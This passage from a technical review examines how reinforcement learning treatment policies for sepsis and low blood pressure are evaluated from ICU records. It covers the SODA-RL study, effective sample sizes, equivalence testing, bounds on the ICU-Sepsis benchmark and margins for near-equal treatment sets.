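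In the five-patient example, B is one patient in five but has 42% of the weight in the second hour. Suppose B's state shows that B is much sicker than the others, so the model predicts 0.2 good hours for B and 0.8 for each other patient in each hour, whatever the treatment. The average prediction over two hours is 1.36. Adding the weighted errors, 0.03 for each hour, gives a doubly robust estimate of 1.42. The earlier estimate of 1.23 was lower mainly because it weighted a very sick patient so heavily.

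### What the estimates assume

Three assumptions matter most in intensive care. The first is support, which means that clinicians must sometimes have given patients with similar histories each treatment the new policy would give. Wang and Tom note that a model can extrapolate where support is missing, but the result then depends on the model.

The second assumption is that the estimated behaviour policy is accurate. Suppose clinicians gave a treatment half the time and the estimated probability is 0.4. Each ratio is then 25% too high, and after 18 such decisions the weight is too high by a factor of about 55. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* also shows how small differences build up. It trained one network to estimate the behaviour policy and another of the same design, with slightly sharpened probabilities, to imitate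 clinicians. Evaluating the imitation against the behaviour policy on 500 patients gave an effective sample size of 2.46.

The third assumption is that clinicians had no unrecorded reason for their choices that also affects the outcome. Such a reason is called a *hidden confounder*. In *From Observational Data to Clinical Recommendations*, Gutman, Sheiba and colleagues (2025) stress that no test on the data can confirm that there are no hidden confounders, though measuring a missing one could reduce the bias.

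In the meantime, they suggest assuming a maximum strength for the hidden confounding and calculating the range of treatment effects consistent with that limit. If the range includes both benefit and harm, the program can withhold a recommendation. With two treatments, this amounts to offering both and stating that the records are not enough to determine which is better.

A program's summary of a patient can lose facts that were recorded. Gottesman and colleagues grouped patients' measurements into 100 clusters and learned a sepsis policy from them. They repeated the clustering four times from different random starting points. The new policies agreed with the original on only 26% of treatment choices, and with 200 clusters agreement fell to 14%. A designer could thus produce very different policies just by rerunning one program, and their differences would not show that they represent distinct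 clinical strategies.

### What "no significant difference" is worth

Suppose 14% of patients die under each of two policies, and each estimate has an effective sample size of 220. If the estimates are independent, the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\times0.14\times0.86}{220}}\approx0.033$$

and the 95% interval extends 6.5 percentage points either way. Even if the two estimates came out identical, one policy could be causing six more deaths per hundred patients than the other.

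A test this weak would miss a true difference of 6.5 points about half the time. The true difference would have to be about 9 points for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting it. A finding of "no significant difference" therefore gives almost no information about whether a small or moderate difference exists. Even these figures are optimistic, because the calculation ignores hidden confounding and errors in estimating the behaviour policy.

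Researchers need a different test to show that two policies are equivalent. Clinicians set a margin, say 2 percentage points of mortality. The researchers then test two claims: that the first policy is worse by at least the margin, and that it is better by at least the margin. They may call the policies equivalent only if they can reject both claims. At the usual 5% level, this is the same as checking that the 90% interval for the difference in mortality lies within the margin. That is slightly easier to satisfy than requiring the same of the 95% intervals in the earlier table.

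With an effective sample size of 220, the 90% interval extends 5.4 points either way, so no result could establish equivalence within 2 points. For an 80% chance of establishing it when the policies are equal, each policy would need an effective sample size of about 5,200. If only 25 of every 3,855 patients were usable, as in the experiment by Gottesman and colleagues, reaching that size would take about 800,000 sepsis patients.

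With fewer patients, a test for a difference is more likely to find none, while an equivalence test is less likely to show equivalence. This matters for Marrero's lists of "similar" treatments, where the cut-off shrinks as the number of simulated outcomes grows. Running the simulation for longer would shorten the list without adding any information about patients.

### Comparing policies on the same patients

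The interval of ±6.5 points treats the two estimates as if they came from separate groups of patients. In practice researchers usually evaluate both policies on the same records, and the variance of the difference is then

$$\text{Var}(\hat V_1-\hat V_2)=\text{Var}(\hat V_1)+\text{Var}(\hat V_2)-2\,\text{Cov}(\hat V_1,\hat V_2)$$

If a sample includes unusually sick patients, both estimates fall and the difference between them changes less. With a correlation of 0.8 between the estimates, the interval for the difference would narrow from ±6.5 to ±2.9 points, as much as it would with five times as many patients. Researchers can calculate a paired interval by repeatedly resampling the patients and evaluating both policies on each resample.

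The language-model study used data from 571 patients at a hospital in Beijing to compare a policy that imitates clinicians with a version that samples eight treatments from the imitation policy and picks a high-scoring one. Fitted Q evaluation gave overlapping intervals of 0.222 to 0.259 for the imitation policy and 0.198 to 0.234 for the sampling version. The paired difference, sampling minus imitation, was −0.024, with an interval of −0.034 to −0.015, so the imitation policy had the higher estimated value, which the two separate intervals alone would not show.

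The doubly robust estimate of the same difference was +0.010, with an interval of −0.046 to 0.062. The two methods ranked the policies in opposite orders, and the more precise estimate came from the method that relies entirely on the outcome model. Pairing reduces the noise in a comparison, but it can't correct an outcome model that is biased toward one of the policies.

Pairing also helps less when the policies are very different. If one policy matches patients who received mostly fluids and another matches patients who received mostly vasopressors, their estimates depend on different patients and have little covariance. A useful collection needs policies that differ, so pairing helps least with the comparisons that the collection requires.

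In the study's main result, its language-model policy scored 0.214 higher than the estimated clinician policy on 500 held-out patients from MIMIC-III, on a scale from −1 for death to +1 for survival. The paired interval of 0.091 to 0.300 excludes zero, but it rests on very little information. The effective sample size was 1.9, and one patient had two-thirds of the total weight. Resampling cannot fix this, because it only redraws from the same few patients whose treatment matched the policy.

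The size of the gain is also hard to believe. If stays remained about as long as those in the records, the policy's estimated value of 0.881 would imply a mortality of about 2%, compared with 15% among these patients. Fitted Q evaluation also favoured the policy, and the researchers consider the agreement between the methods more informative. But the doubly robust estimate uses the same fitted predictions, and with an effective sample size of 1.9, the weights can do little to correct errors in them.

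For the Beijing patients, the researchers blended each policy with the local clinicians' behaviour until the weights passed preset checks, including a minimum effective sample size. The estimated gain fell to 0.058, with an interval of −0.043 to 0.172. This result is more credible than the first, but it applies to a blended policy that is closer to what clinicians already do.

### Sets built to contain the best regime

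When data cannot identify a single best policy, statisticians can build a set that probably contains it. *Identifying a set that contains the best dynamic treatment regimes* (the field's term for policies) does this for sequential multiple assignment randomised trials (SMARTs), which randomise patients more than once. *Power Analysis in a SMART Design* (Artman, Nahum-Shani and colleagues, 2018) describes a SMART for people with alcohol problems who all started on the drug naltrexone. The trial randomised the criterion for deciding that the drug was not working, and then randomised the next treatment separately for responders and non-responders. These choices formed eight regimes.

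The method, called *multiple comparisons with the best*, keeps regime $i$ if its estimated outcome $\hat\theta_i$ is not too far below any other:

$$\hat\theta_i\ \ge\ \max_{j\ne i}\left[\hat\theta_j-c_i\,\sigma_{ij}\right]$$

Here $\sigma_{ij}$ is the standard error of the difference between regimes $i$ and $j$. It accounts for pairing, because one patient's treatment can be consistent with several regimes. The multiplier $c_i$ is large enough that the set includes the truly best regime with a chosen probability, usually 95%. With eight regimes, comparing each one only with the best takes 7 comparisons, whereas comparing every pair takes 28. Fewer comparisons require a milder correction for multiple testing, so the method can exclude more inferior regimes.

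Suppose four regimes have estimated survival of 86%, 84%, 80% and 75%, and each difference has a standard error of 3.3 points, as in the calculation above. The multiplier is then about 2.1, so the set includes every regime within about 7 points of the highest estimate and excludes only the one at 75%. With four times as many patients and the same estimates, the cut-off would be about 3.4 points, and the set would also exclude the regime at 80%.

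Regimes in such a set are statistically indistinguishable from the best one, but some may still be substantially worse. *A joint longitudinal-survival framework for dynamic treatment regimen evaluation* (2026) accurately describes its set as the regimes "statistically indistinguishable from the optimal". *Adjusting for Partial Compliance in SMARTs* (2020) suggests considering side effects when choosing from the set, which is sensible if the regimes are close in value. But in the example above, a patient who picked the 80% regime for its mild side effects might unknowingly give up six points of survival.

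Artman and colleagues address this problem when planning the study. Investigators choose the smallest difference that would matter to patients, then enrol enough people to have, say, an 80% chance of excluding every regime that is worse than the best by at least that much. The regimes left in the set are then probably close to the best. Researchers using past hospital records can't plan their sample size this way, because the effective sample size depends on what clinicians happened to do. Without randomisation, there may also be hidden confounding, which the 95% guarantee does not cover.

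Some policies could not be ranked even with unlimited records. *Optimal Dynamic Treatment Regimes and Partial Welfare Ordering* (2019) covers cases where the data determine only a lower and an upper limit on the difference in value between two policies. If zero lies between those limits, the two policies cannot be ranked. The paper sketches a confidence set that removes policies only when they are significantly worse than others. A study of a sepsis benchmark uses similar limits to find out which policy comparisons the benchmark can support.

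### Bounds on the ICU-Sepsis benchmark

ICU-Sepsis is a simulation of sepsis treatment, built from MIMIC-III so that researchers could compare policies exactly. It has 713 patient states and 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses. Survival scores 1 and death scores 0, so a policy's value is the probability that a patient treated under it survives.

The benchmark estimates what follows a treatment in a given state only if clinicians gave it more than 20 times in that state. Of the 17,825 combinations of state and treatment, 2,238 meet this threshold. The other 87% are called unsupported, and the benchmark must use made-up outcomes for them.

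Alif, Mustari and Afrin (2026), in *Which Comparisons Can a Clinical Offline RL Benchmark Support?*, examined the benchmark's two rules for handling unsupported treatments. Under the default *mean rule*, an unsupported treatment has the average effect of the supported treatments in the same state. Under the *terminate rule*, a patient given an unsupported treatment dies immediately. A policy that picks treatments at random has a value of 0.78 under the mean rule, almost the same as the clinicians' 0.782, but only 0.01 under the terminate rule.

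Neither rule is realistic, but together they can bound a policy's true value. No outcome is worse than death, so the terminate rule gives a lower bound whatever unsupported treatments do. The mean rule gives an upper bound if these treatments have no *hidden benefit*, meaning they are no better than the average of the supported ones. Without that assumption, the upper bound assumes that every patient who receives an unsupported treatment survives. This upper bound equals the lower bound plus the probability that the policy ever gives an unsupported treatment.

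The table shows these bounds for five policies. BCQ is a method for learning policies from fixed records.

| Policy | Chance of ever giving an unsupported treatment | Lower bound | Upper bound, no hidden benefit | Upper bound, no assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best policy using supported treatments | 0% | 0.875 | 0.875 | 0.875 |
| BCQ, supported treatments only | 0% | 0.803 | 0.803 | 0.803 |
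| BCQ, unrestricted | 13.3% | 0.705 | 0.802 | 0.838 |
| Clinicians | 47.6% | 0.416 | 0.782 | 0.892 |
| Random | 98.9% | 0.008 | 0.780 | 0.997 |

Alif and colleagues *certify* that one policy beats another if its lower bound exceeds the other's upper bound. The best supported policy is certified to beat unrestricted BCQ without any further assumption, because its lower bound of 0.875 exceeds unrestricted BCQ's upper bound of 0.838. Restricted BCQ has a lower bound of 0.803, so it is certified to beat unrestricted BCQ only if we assume there is no hidden benefit, which reduces unrestricted BCQ's upper bound to 0.802. Without that assumption, none of the 19 policies compared is certified to beat the clinicians, or even random treatment.

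They then applied the test to policies from 20 learning methods, each trained on 50 simulated sets of records. Without the assumption, the test certified 53.5% of all comparisons. Nearly all of these were between policies that never give unsupported treatments, and the choice of rule cannot affect those comparisons. The test certified only 6.6% of the comparisons that the choice of rule can affect.

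Assuming no hidden benefit raised this to 46.3%, but allowing just a tenth of the largest possible hidden benefit cut it to 24.9%. For unrestricted BCQ, that tenth would raise survival by at most 0.4 percentage points, and a ranking that depends on ruling out so small an effect isn't much use to a clinician.

The mean rule also creates false ties. For any policy that gives unsupported treatments, there is another that gives supported ones instead, and the rule assigns both exactly the same value. In one such pair, both policies scored 0.7906 under the mean rule, but the unrestricted one scored 0.7801 under the terminate rule. A designer looking for distinct policies of equal value would find many such pairs on this benchmark, but their equal scores would not be evidence about patients.

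Alif and colleagues checked the certificates against known answers by building similar benchmarks from a sepsis simulator. When they used the simulator's true probabilities for the supported treatments, all 152,237 certified comparisons were correct. The proof alone guaranteed most of them, but 41,907 relied on the assumption of no hidden benefit.

Real benchmarks have to estimate these probabilities from records. When Alif and colleagues did this, 10.6% of certified comparisons were wrong on the sepsis simulator and 9.2% were wrong on a set of artificial problems. On the sepsis simulator, the error rate was 14.4% for pairs of policies that use only supported treatments and 2.7% for other pairs. Restricting policies to supported treatments therefore removes the dependence on invented outcomes but leaves the errors from limited data. In one setting with 2,000 simulated patients, five such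 policies appeared to beat a sixth, and all 89 of their certified wins were wrong.

Wider intervals reduced errors but supported fewer conclusions. Resampling the simulated patients cut the error rate from 11.0% to 2.4%, but only about half of all comparisons remained certified. Intervals with a strict 95% guarantee covered at least 94% of the possible range of values, and no comparisons were certified.

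Hidden information caused the most errors. When Alif and colleagues removed diabetes status from the records but let the simulated physician still see it, 43.7% of certified comparisons were wrong. Removing glucose as well lowered the rate to 9.8%, so hiding more information does not always cause more errors. The bounds do not indicate either problem.

### Clinical checks on policies with good scores

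Some researchers plot mortality against the gap between the dose a policy recommends and the dose the patient received, instead of using a formal estimator. Mortality is often lowest where the gap is zero, but this does not show that following the policy saves lives. Gottesman and colleagues found similar U-shaped curves for a policy that chooses at random and for one that never treats. Sicker patients receive larger doses and die more often, so a policy that recommends small doses will produce this pattern whether or not it is good.

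A more useful check is to change one measurement and see whether the policy responds sensibly. *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* (Ren and Liao, 2026) tests two sepsis policies this way. MedDT imitates clinicians using the patient's measurements and earlier treatments, while HCT-RL, which the paper introduces, uses only the measurements. MedDT scored slightly better on fitted Q evaluation (65.29 versus 63.43) and was much closer to what clinicians had done. Based on these scores, a designer might reasonably offer the two as near-equivalent.

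Ren and Liao then raised each patient's lactate in steps, leaving everything else unchanged. High lactate is a sign that tissues are short of oxygen, and guidelines recommend more intensive treatment for it. HCT-RL increased treatment by about 10% over the range, while MedDT reduced it by about 15% at moderate to high levels and by less at the highest levels.

Ren and Liao explain MedDT's behaviour by noting that very sick patients often move to comfort care, when clinicians withdraw vasopressors because the goal of treatment has changed. The records do not label these decisions, so a program that imitates clinicians can learn to treat less as patients get worse. This explanation is plausible, but they could not confirm it without the labels.

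The audit has other limits. It compared only two policies, one of them the researchers' own, and ran the lactate test on a single trained version of each. Changing lactate alone may also create patients who could not exist, since lactate usually rises along with other signs of illness. Ren and Liao accept that a policy can pass and still fail to improve survival. But the test is easy to run, and it showed that two policies with nearly equal scores would change treatment in opposite directions for a patient with rising lactate.

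## Distinct policies for low blood pressure: the SODA-RL study

The proposal to show clinicians several whole policies learned from intensive care records comes mainly from a 2020 study by Futoma and colleagues, who looked for several plausible treatments for low blood pressure among those clinicians already use. Their method, SODA-RL (Safely Optimized, Diverse and Accurate Reinforcement Learning), learns several policies together and favours differences between them. The resulting policies differ, but the evidence that they are similar in value is weak.

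### The records and the reward

Of the 10,142 stays, the researchers held out 3,142 for testing. They divided the first 72 hours of each stay into hourly steps. They defined a bolus as at least 200 ml of fluid within an hour and sorted boluses into three sizes, the largest being 1 to 2 litres. These three sizes and "no bolus" make up the four fluid levels in the 20 actions.

The hourly reward has a maximum of 1 and falls once mean arterial pressure drops below 65 mmHg. Its slope changes at 60 and 55 mmHg. Hours in which the patient produces less than 30 ml of urine have a separate scale.

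The program learns only from what clinicians did. The researchers use this reward only after training, to score the finished policies, so a different reward would change the scores but not the policies. Masood and Doshi-Velez (2019) had already trained policies this way in *Diversity-Inducing Policy Gradient*. They favoured policies that made the recorded treatments likely because, they explained, it is hard to search for a policy by maximising its reweighted value when policies are complex and stays are long. But this training does not steer a policy towards treatments that work better.

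### The training objective

In outline, the program looks for policies $\pi_1,\dots,\pi_K$ that minimise

$$\sum_{k}\ell(\pi_k,\mu)-\lambda\sum_{j<k}D(\pi_j,\pi_k),\qquad \pi_k(a\mid s)\approx 0\ \text{ wherever }\ \mu(a\mid s)<\varepsilon$$

The condition on the right is the safety rule. For each patient-hour, the program finds the 100 most similar patient-hours and bans any action that clinicians took in fewer than 3 of them (ε = 0.03).

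The term $\ell$ keeps each policy close to clinicians' behaviour. The researchers tried two versions. *Cross-entropy* penalises a policy for giving a low probability to the action the clinician took. The other measures the distance between the policy's probabilities and those of the behaviour policy $\mu$.

That distance is the *symmetric KL divergence* (after Kullback and Leibler), which also serves as $D$, the bonus for difference between policies. For two sets of action probabilities $p$ and $q$, it is

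$$D(p,q)=\sum_a\big(p(a)-q(a)\big)\ln\frac{p(a)}{q(a)}$$

Suppose one policy gives fluids with probability 0.8 and a vasopressor with probability 0.2, while another gives each with probability 0.5. The divergence between them is 0.3 × ln 1.6 − 0.3 × ln 0.4, or about 0.42, whereas it would be zero if the policies were identical.

This measure has two drawbacks for medicine. If one policy gives a treatment to 5% of patients and another gives it to 0.01%, the divergence is 0.31, although the two would treat about 95 in 100 patients alike. The measure also ignores what the actions are, so moving probability from a low to a medium dose of vasopressor gets the same bonus as moving it from a vasopressor to a fluid bolus.

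The weight λ sets how much difference counts, and a small change in it can abruptly change the policies. Suppose clinicians split evenly between fluids and vasopressors, and the program trains two policies using the KL version of $\ell$. If one policy moves to 80/20 and the other to 20/80, each is 0.42 from the clinicians and they are 1.66 from each other. The bonus outweighs the penalty only if λ is above one half. Below that threshold, both policies keep the clinicians' even split. Above it, the bonus exceeds the penalty by more the further apart the policies move.

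### What the runs produced

The researchers trained four policies at a time and discarded any with an effective sample size below 50 on the held-out patients. They then removed parts of the objective to see what each contributed. The table shows every setting in which at least one policy was kept. The top row, with λ = 0.4, is the run they describe in detail. The held-out patients scored 37.9 on average under their clinicians' treatment.

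| Weight on difference | Safety rule | Closeness term | Policies kept | Mean value (± spread) | Mean effective sample size | Mean difference between policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | yes | KL | 3 | 35.4 ± 1.5 | 222 | 2.05 |
| High | yes | cross-entropy | 3 | 34.3 ± 0.1 | 352 | 1.95 |
| High | yes | none | 4 | 35.9 ± 1.5 | 311 | 3.27 |
| Low | yes | KL | 4 | 36.7 ± 0.1 | 283 | 0.00 |
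| None | yes | KL | 4 | 36.7 ± 0.1 | 284 | 0.00 |
| None | yes | cross-entropy | 4 | 38.3 ± 0.3 | 96 | 0.01 |
| High | no | KL | 2 | 41.7 ± 0.4 | 235 | 2.90 |

With a low weight on difference, the program produced four nearly identical policies, as the tipping argument predicts. The safety rule mattered most for evaluation. With the rule, 22 of 28 policies passed the check on effective sample size, compared with only 2 of 28 without it.

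Those two have the highest scores in the table, but on average each assigned a non-negligible probability to a banned action about 29,000 times. Futoma and colleagues describe banned actions as never seen before in similar patients, though the threshold also bans actions seen once or twice.

The score of 41.7 must come partly from giving more weight to patients with longer stays, because better blood pressure alone could not raise it that high. The average reward across all hours in the data was 0.978, so patients lost at most 0.022 × 72, or 1.6 points, per stay. Perfect blood pressure during the same hours would have raised the clinicians' score from 37.9 to at most 39.5. Because the score adds up hourly rewards, a patient who stays for 72 hours can collect about 51 points, while one who recovers and leaves, or dies, after 24 hours can collect only about 21.

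### How the three policies differ

In the featured run, the first policy favours high doses of vasopressor with fluids, low doses without fluids, and medium fluid boluses without a vasopressor. The second mostly gives lower doses of vasopressor, whatever the amount of fluid. The third gives various amounts of fluid with low to moderate doses of vasopressor. None of them is simply "fluids first" or "vasopressors first", and a clinician would struggle to give the first a short label.

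The study illustrates the contrast with a 79-year-old patient two hours after admission. Fourteen of the 20 actions passed the safety rule. The clinicians gave a low dose of vasopressor and no fluid, and the first policy strongly favours the same treatment. The second also favours vasopressor without fluid, but at a medium dose. The third spreads its probability over several other actions.

A bigger problem with this example is that the patient's record contains no blood pressure reading for the previous hour. The program's summary nevertheless lists a mean arterial pressure of 77 mmHg, well above the target. Another of the study's example patients, also without readings, has exactly the same blood pressure, heart rate, breathing rate, oxygen saturation and urine output, so the program apparently filled in standard values for both. The clinicians presumably knew the patient's real blood pressure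 when they chose a vasopressor. The 14 permitted actions may therefore reflect missing information more than disagreement about how to treat such a patient. Futoma and colleagues concede that their 89 numbers probably do not give a clinician enough information to act on.

The SODA-RL paper also suggests that each policy captures a different set of clinical practices, but the training objective ignores which clinician made each decision. The behaviour policy would be 50/50 if half the clinicians always gave fluids and half always gave vasopressors, but also if every clinician chose by tossing a coin. SODA-RL could not distinguish these cases. *Reinforcement Learning In Partially Verifiable Environments for Colon Cancer Treatment Planning* (2026) uses the term "clinician practice phenotype" for a recurrent pattern in how clinicians gather evidence, interpret it and choose treatments. Showing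 that such a phenotype exists would require comparing clinicians in similar situations and adjusting for differences between their patients. Until someone does this for low blood pressure, the three policies are best regarded as three ways of dividing up the recorded treatments.

### Are the values comparable?

Futoma and colleagues conclude that their policies perform comparably to the clinicians. The featured policies average 2.5 points less, a difference of under 7%. But on these figures, the clinicians' patients lost only about 1 point per stay to low blood pressure. If stays were equally long under the new policies, the 2.5-point gap would mean that patients lost more than three times as many points to low blood pressure. If the gap instead comes from shorter stays, it may have nothing to do with blood pressure. The published figures do not show which explanation is right.

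The three policies' estimated values may not be close to one another either. The ± 1.5 in the table is their standard deviation, so the highest and lowest must be at least 2.5 points apart.

The ± figures are not confidence intervals. In the run with the KL closeness term and no bonus for difference, all four policies were near-copies of the clinicians. Their estimates agreed to within a fraction of a point but averaged 36.7, more than a point below the clinicians. The four near-copies trained with cross-entropy averaged 38.3. Because all eight policies are close to the behaviour policy, much of the 1.6-point gap between the two runs is probably estimation error, which the ± figures of 0.1 and 0.3 do not reflect.

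The study reports no confidence interval for the difference between any two policies and no equivalence test. The researchers also used the held-out patients twice, first to discard one of the four policies and then to score the other three. They didn't consider value when discarding, which limits the bias, but the reported effective sample sizes will still tend to be larger than they would be on new patients. Using a separate group of patients for the discarding step would have avoided this.

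The three policies could count as near-equivalent if clinicians accepted a margin of around 10%, but nobody set a margin in advance. The policies may well be statistically indistinguishable, given effective sample sizes of about 220, but the study gives no grounds for calling them equivalent.

### Is common practice a fair stand-in for safety?

SODA-RL treats an action as safe if clinicians took it often enough in similar patients. The researchers chose this rule largely for practical reasons. Without it, training usually ends in policies whose value they cannot estimate from the records, or in recommendations with unknown effects. Under the rule, every option also comes from existing variation in practice, so experts can begin by reading the charts of patients who received that option.

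This is a sensible filter against wild extrapolation, but three similar cases are weak evidence of safety. Even if all three patients did well, the true rate of serious harm could be as high as 63%, because at that rate three patients in a row would still escape harm 5% of the time.

The rule also limits which actions a policy may take, but not how often it may take them. If clinicians gave a treatment to 3 patients in 100, perhaps for a reason missing from the records, a policy could recommend it for all 100. The closeness term discourages this. When the researchers removed the term, the policies often confidently recommended actions that clinicians rarely chose.

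A common treatment can also be a bad one. *Decision-Point Guided Safe Policy Improvement* (Sharma, Benac and colleagues, 2024), which shares an author with SODA-RL, warns that experts can make systematic errors. It adds that policies restricted to observed actions can become unsafe when the data contain even a few noisy actions or outcomes.

Evidence from sedation supports the same conclusion. *On Safer Reinforcement Learning for Sedation and Analgesia in Intensive Care* (Romero-Hernández and Camara, 2026) used records from 47,144 stays to develop two policies for painkillers and sedatives, both with a penalty for departing from clinicians' doses. One policy aimed only to reduce pain, and the other also aimed to reduce deaths up to 30 days after discharge. Patients died more often when their treatment was closer to the pain-only policy (a correlation of 0.119) and less often when it was closer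 to the joint policy (−0.316).

These correlations do not show that either policy changes survival, since sicker patients receive different doses anyway. The researchers traced the contrast to how the policies responded to patients with many other illnesses. Penalising departures from practice did not determine how to treat those patients.

The rule against rare actions can also be too strict. On the ICU-Sepsis benchmark, Alif and colleagues estimated a 48% chance that clinicians give at least one rarely recorded treatment during a stay. Some of these treatments may be mistakes, but others may be good responses to unusual patients, and the rule excludes both.

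### Other ways to measure difference

SODA-RL compares policies one hour at a time, so it can understate a single early decision that changes everything afterwards. Masood and Doshi-Velez had compared whole courses of treatment instead, giving the example of recovery through surgery or through prolonged therapy. Their measure, the *maximum mean discrepancy*, is

$$\text{MMD}^2=\bar k_{11}+\bar k_{22}-2\,\bar k_{12}$$

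Each $\bar k$ is the average similarity of two courses of treatment, on a scale from 0 to 1. $\bar k_{11}$ compares courses from the first policy, $\bar k_{22}$ compares courses from the second, and $\bar k_{12}$ compares a course from one with a course from the other. If the average similarity is 0.9 within each policy and 0.2 between policies, the result is 0.9 + 0.9 − 2 × 0.2 = 1.4. If all three averages are 0.9, the result is zero.

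The SODA-RL study's program learned policies one after another, giving each new policy a bonus for its distance from the nearest earlier one. In a simulated task with four possible goals, four policies together reached all four. The researchers could not simulate new courses of treatment from hospital records, so they compared the policies by the probabilities each gave to the recorded courses.

Masood and Doshi-Velez applied this method to 9,860 stays with low blood pressure, using half-hour steps and 36 actions. The four policies scored about 9.33, compared with 9.29 for clinicians. One was nearly deterministic and favoured a low dose of vasopressor with a medium amount of fluid, while two others were more likely to use higher doses of vasopressor. Masood and Doshi-Velez say the four cannot be told apart by value alone, but they give no intervals or effective sample sizes to support this.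 SODA-RL improved on this work by adding the safety rule and reporting how much data supported each estimate.

Research on robots and simulated agents often uses the *occupancy measure*, which records how often a policy leads to each state and takes each action there. *AutoQD* (2025) notes that, when the state is fully observed, this measure completely describes a policy's behaviour. *Dual-Force* (2025) uses it to learn diverse policies from fixed data while imitating an expert. In intensive care, however, researchers would have to estimate which states an untested policy leads patients into, which is as hard as estimating its value. SODA-RL avoids this problem by comparing action probabilities in recorded states.

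The robotics work also offers a remedy for SODA-RL's neglect of value during training. *Trajectory First* (2025) describes a formulation, due to Zahavy and colleagues, that maximises difference only among policies whose value is at least a fraction α of the best:

$$\max_{\Pi}\ \text{Diversity}(\Pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad V(\pi)\ge\alpha V^*\ \text{ for every }\pi\in\Pi$$

With α = 0.95 and the clinicians' 37.9 in place of the unknown $V^*$, the floor would be 36.0. The average value of SODA-RL's featured policies is below that. A program using hospital records could only compare estimated values with such a floor, so errors in those estimates would affect which policies it chose.

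### Later methods based on variation in practice

Later work has focused more on reliable evaluation and less on finding distinct strategies. In *Identifying Decision Points for Safe and Interpretable Reinforcement Learning in Hypotension Treatment*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2021) looked for moments when clinicians treated similar patients differently. They counted an action as valid only if it appeared in at least 20 sufficiently similar records. They reduced the actions to four (nothing, fluids, vasopressors, or both) and grouped the moments of disagreement into 33 clusters, few enough for intensive care doctors to inspect.

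The researchers then derived three policies, each from a different reward function. The estimated values were −0.93, −0.94 and −0.94, compared with −1.11 for clinicians. The effective sample sizes were about 1,900, from 3,914 held-out stays. They were this large partly because the researchers capped the largest weights, which reduces noise but adds bias. All three policies were largely similar to clinicians' practice. Comparing them is useful for showing that the choice of reward made little difference, but they offer a clinician little real choice.

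Sharma and colleagues also filter actions by outcome. Their program recommends an action only if it appears often enough in the records and its estimated value is at least as high as that of usual care. Otherwise, the program leaves the decision to the clinician. This filter would exclude a common treatment that appears to do worse than usual care, which SODA-RL's filter would allow.

*Pragmatic Policy Development via Interpretable Behavior Cloning* (Matsson, Litman and Johansson, 2025) is the recent work most similar to SODA-RL, but its method is simpler. The method fits a decision tree that groups patients by how clinicians treated them, then keeps only the $k$ most common treatments in each group. Suppose clinicians gave a small bolus to 50% of a group, a low dose of vasopressor to 30%, and other treatments to the rest. With $k=2$, the policy gives the bolus with probability 0.5/0.8 =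 62.5% and the vasopressor with probability 37.5%. In practice, the clinician would choose between the two, using these probabilities as a guide.

They tested this on 11,482 sepsis patients from MIMIC-III, scoring survival as +100 and death as −100, and averaged the results over 50 random splits of the data:

| Policy | Estimated value | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| Most common treatment | 74.1 | 64 |
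| Two most common | 74.6 | 278 |
| Three most common | 75.1 | 629 |
| Four reinforcement learning methods | 67.3 to 89.3 | 2 to 19 |
| Random treatment | 97.9 | 1.6 |
| Clinicians | 71.6 | 2,297 |

Random treatment has the highest score but the least information behind it, which is a good reason to distrust the high scores of the reinforcement learning policies too. The score of the policy that allows three treatments has a much firmer basis. If that policy's advantage over clinicians is real, and clinicians choose among the three treatments in the same proportions as before, it would mean 1.75 fewer deaths per 100 patients. But the policy's estimated value was below 73.7 or above 76.6 in half of the 50 splits, and Matsson and colleagues do not report a confidence interval for the difference between the policy and clinicians.

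This method gives up most of what made SODA-RL's collection interesting, because the options for $k=2$ always include the option for $k=1$, so a minority strategy that some clinicians follow throughout a stay never appears as a separate policy. It also depends on the same assumption that the recorded state includes everything that affects both treatment and outcome. Matsson and colleagues can attribute the variation within a group to clinicians' habits only if this assumption holds. For SODA-RL's 79-year-old patient, the recorded state apparently did not include a current blood pressure.

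## Near-equal treatments and competing goals in ICU records

SODA-RL gives clinicians a few whole policies to choose from. Tang and colleagues instead learned a set-valued policy for sepsis. Of the 20,940 patients in their data, 2,883 died in hospital.

For each four-hour interval, the researchers combined five levels of fluid with five levels of vasopressor into 25 dose combinations. They set the fluid levels to resemble real boluses, from none to more than 2 litres, on the advice of a critical care doctor. For each state, the program could normally offer only doses that appeared in that state at least five times in the training records. The researchers tried margins of up to 10% and focused on ζ = 0.05, which gave half the states more than one option.

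### What a 5% margin means in deaths

It is hard to judge a loss of 5% when survival scores +100 and death −100, but the scores convert easily into deaths. If a fraction $m$ of patients die, the average score is $100(1-m)-100m$, so

$$m\approx\frac{100-V}{200}$$

This ignores discounting. The test patients scored 73.1 on average under their clinicians' treatment, which converts to a mortality of 13.5%. Actual mortality in the whole cohort was 13.8%, so the conversion works well for the recorded treatment.

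Tang and colleagues evaluated the learned policies with a doubly robust estimator and with a weighted version of it. The ± figures are standard errors:

| Policy | Doubly robust value | Implied mortality | Weighted version | Implied mortality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single best policy | 91.6 ± 0.31 | 4.2% | 92.2 ± 0.23 | 3.9% |
| Set with a 5% margin | 84.3 ± 0.63 | 7.9% | 89.7 ± 0.32 | 5.2% |

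On the doubly robust estimates, replacing the best policy with the set nearly doubles mortality, adding almost four deaths per 100 patients. The increase is about one death per 100, or roughly a third, on the weighted version.

The paper reports that the set's value is within about 5–8% of the best and that this closely matches the margin. But the two estimates in the table are 8.0% and 2.7% below the best, so one is well outside the margin and the other well inside it.

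Even a set that kept exactly to the margin could allow many more deaths. With a best value of 91.6, the floor is 87.0, which corresponds to a mortality of 6.5% instead of 4.2%. In general, a margin of ζ allows deaths to rise by a fraction

$$\frac{\zeta V^*}{100-V^*}$$

A 5% margin allows mortality to rise from 25% to 26.25% when 25% is the best achievable rate, but from 1% to 3.45%, more than three times as high, when the best achievable rate is 1%. Designers could avoid this inconsistency by setting the margin in deaths per 100 patients.

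For the evaluation, Tang and colleagues spread 99% of the probability over the doses on the menu and 1% over the rest. A clinician who always picked the worst listed dose would do worse than this mixture, so the 84.3 isn't a worst-case value either. Yet even the mixture falls below the floor by the doubly robust estimate.

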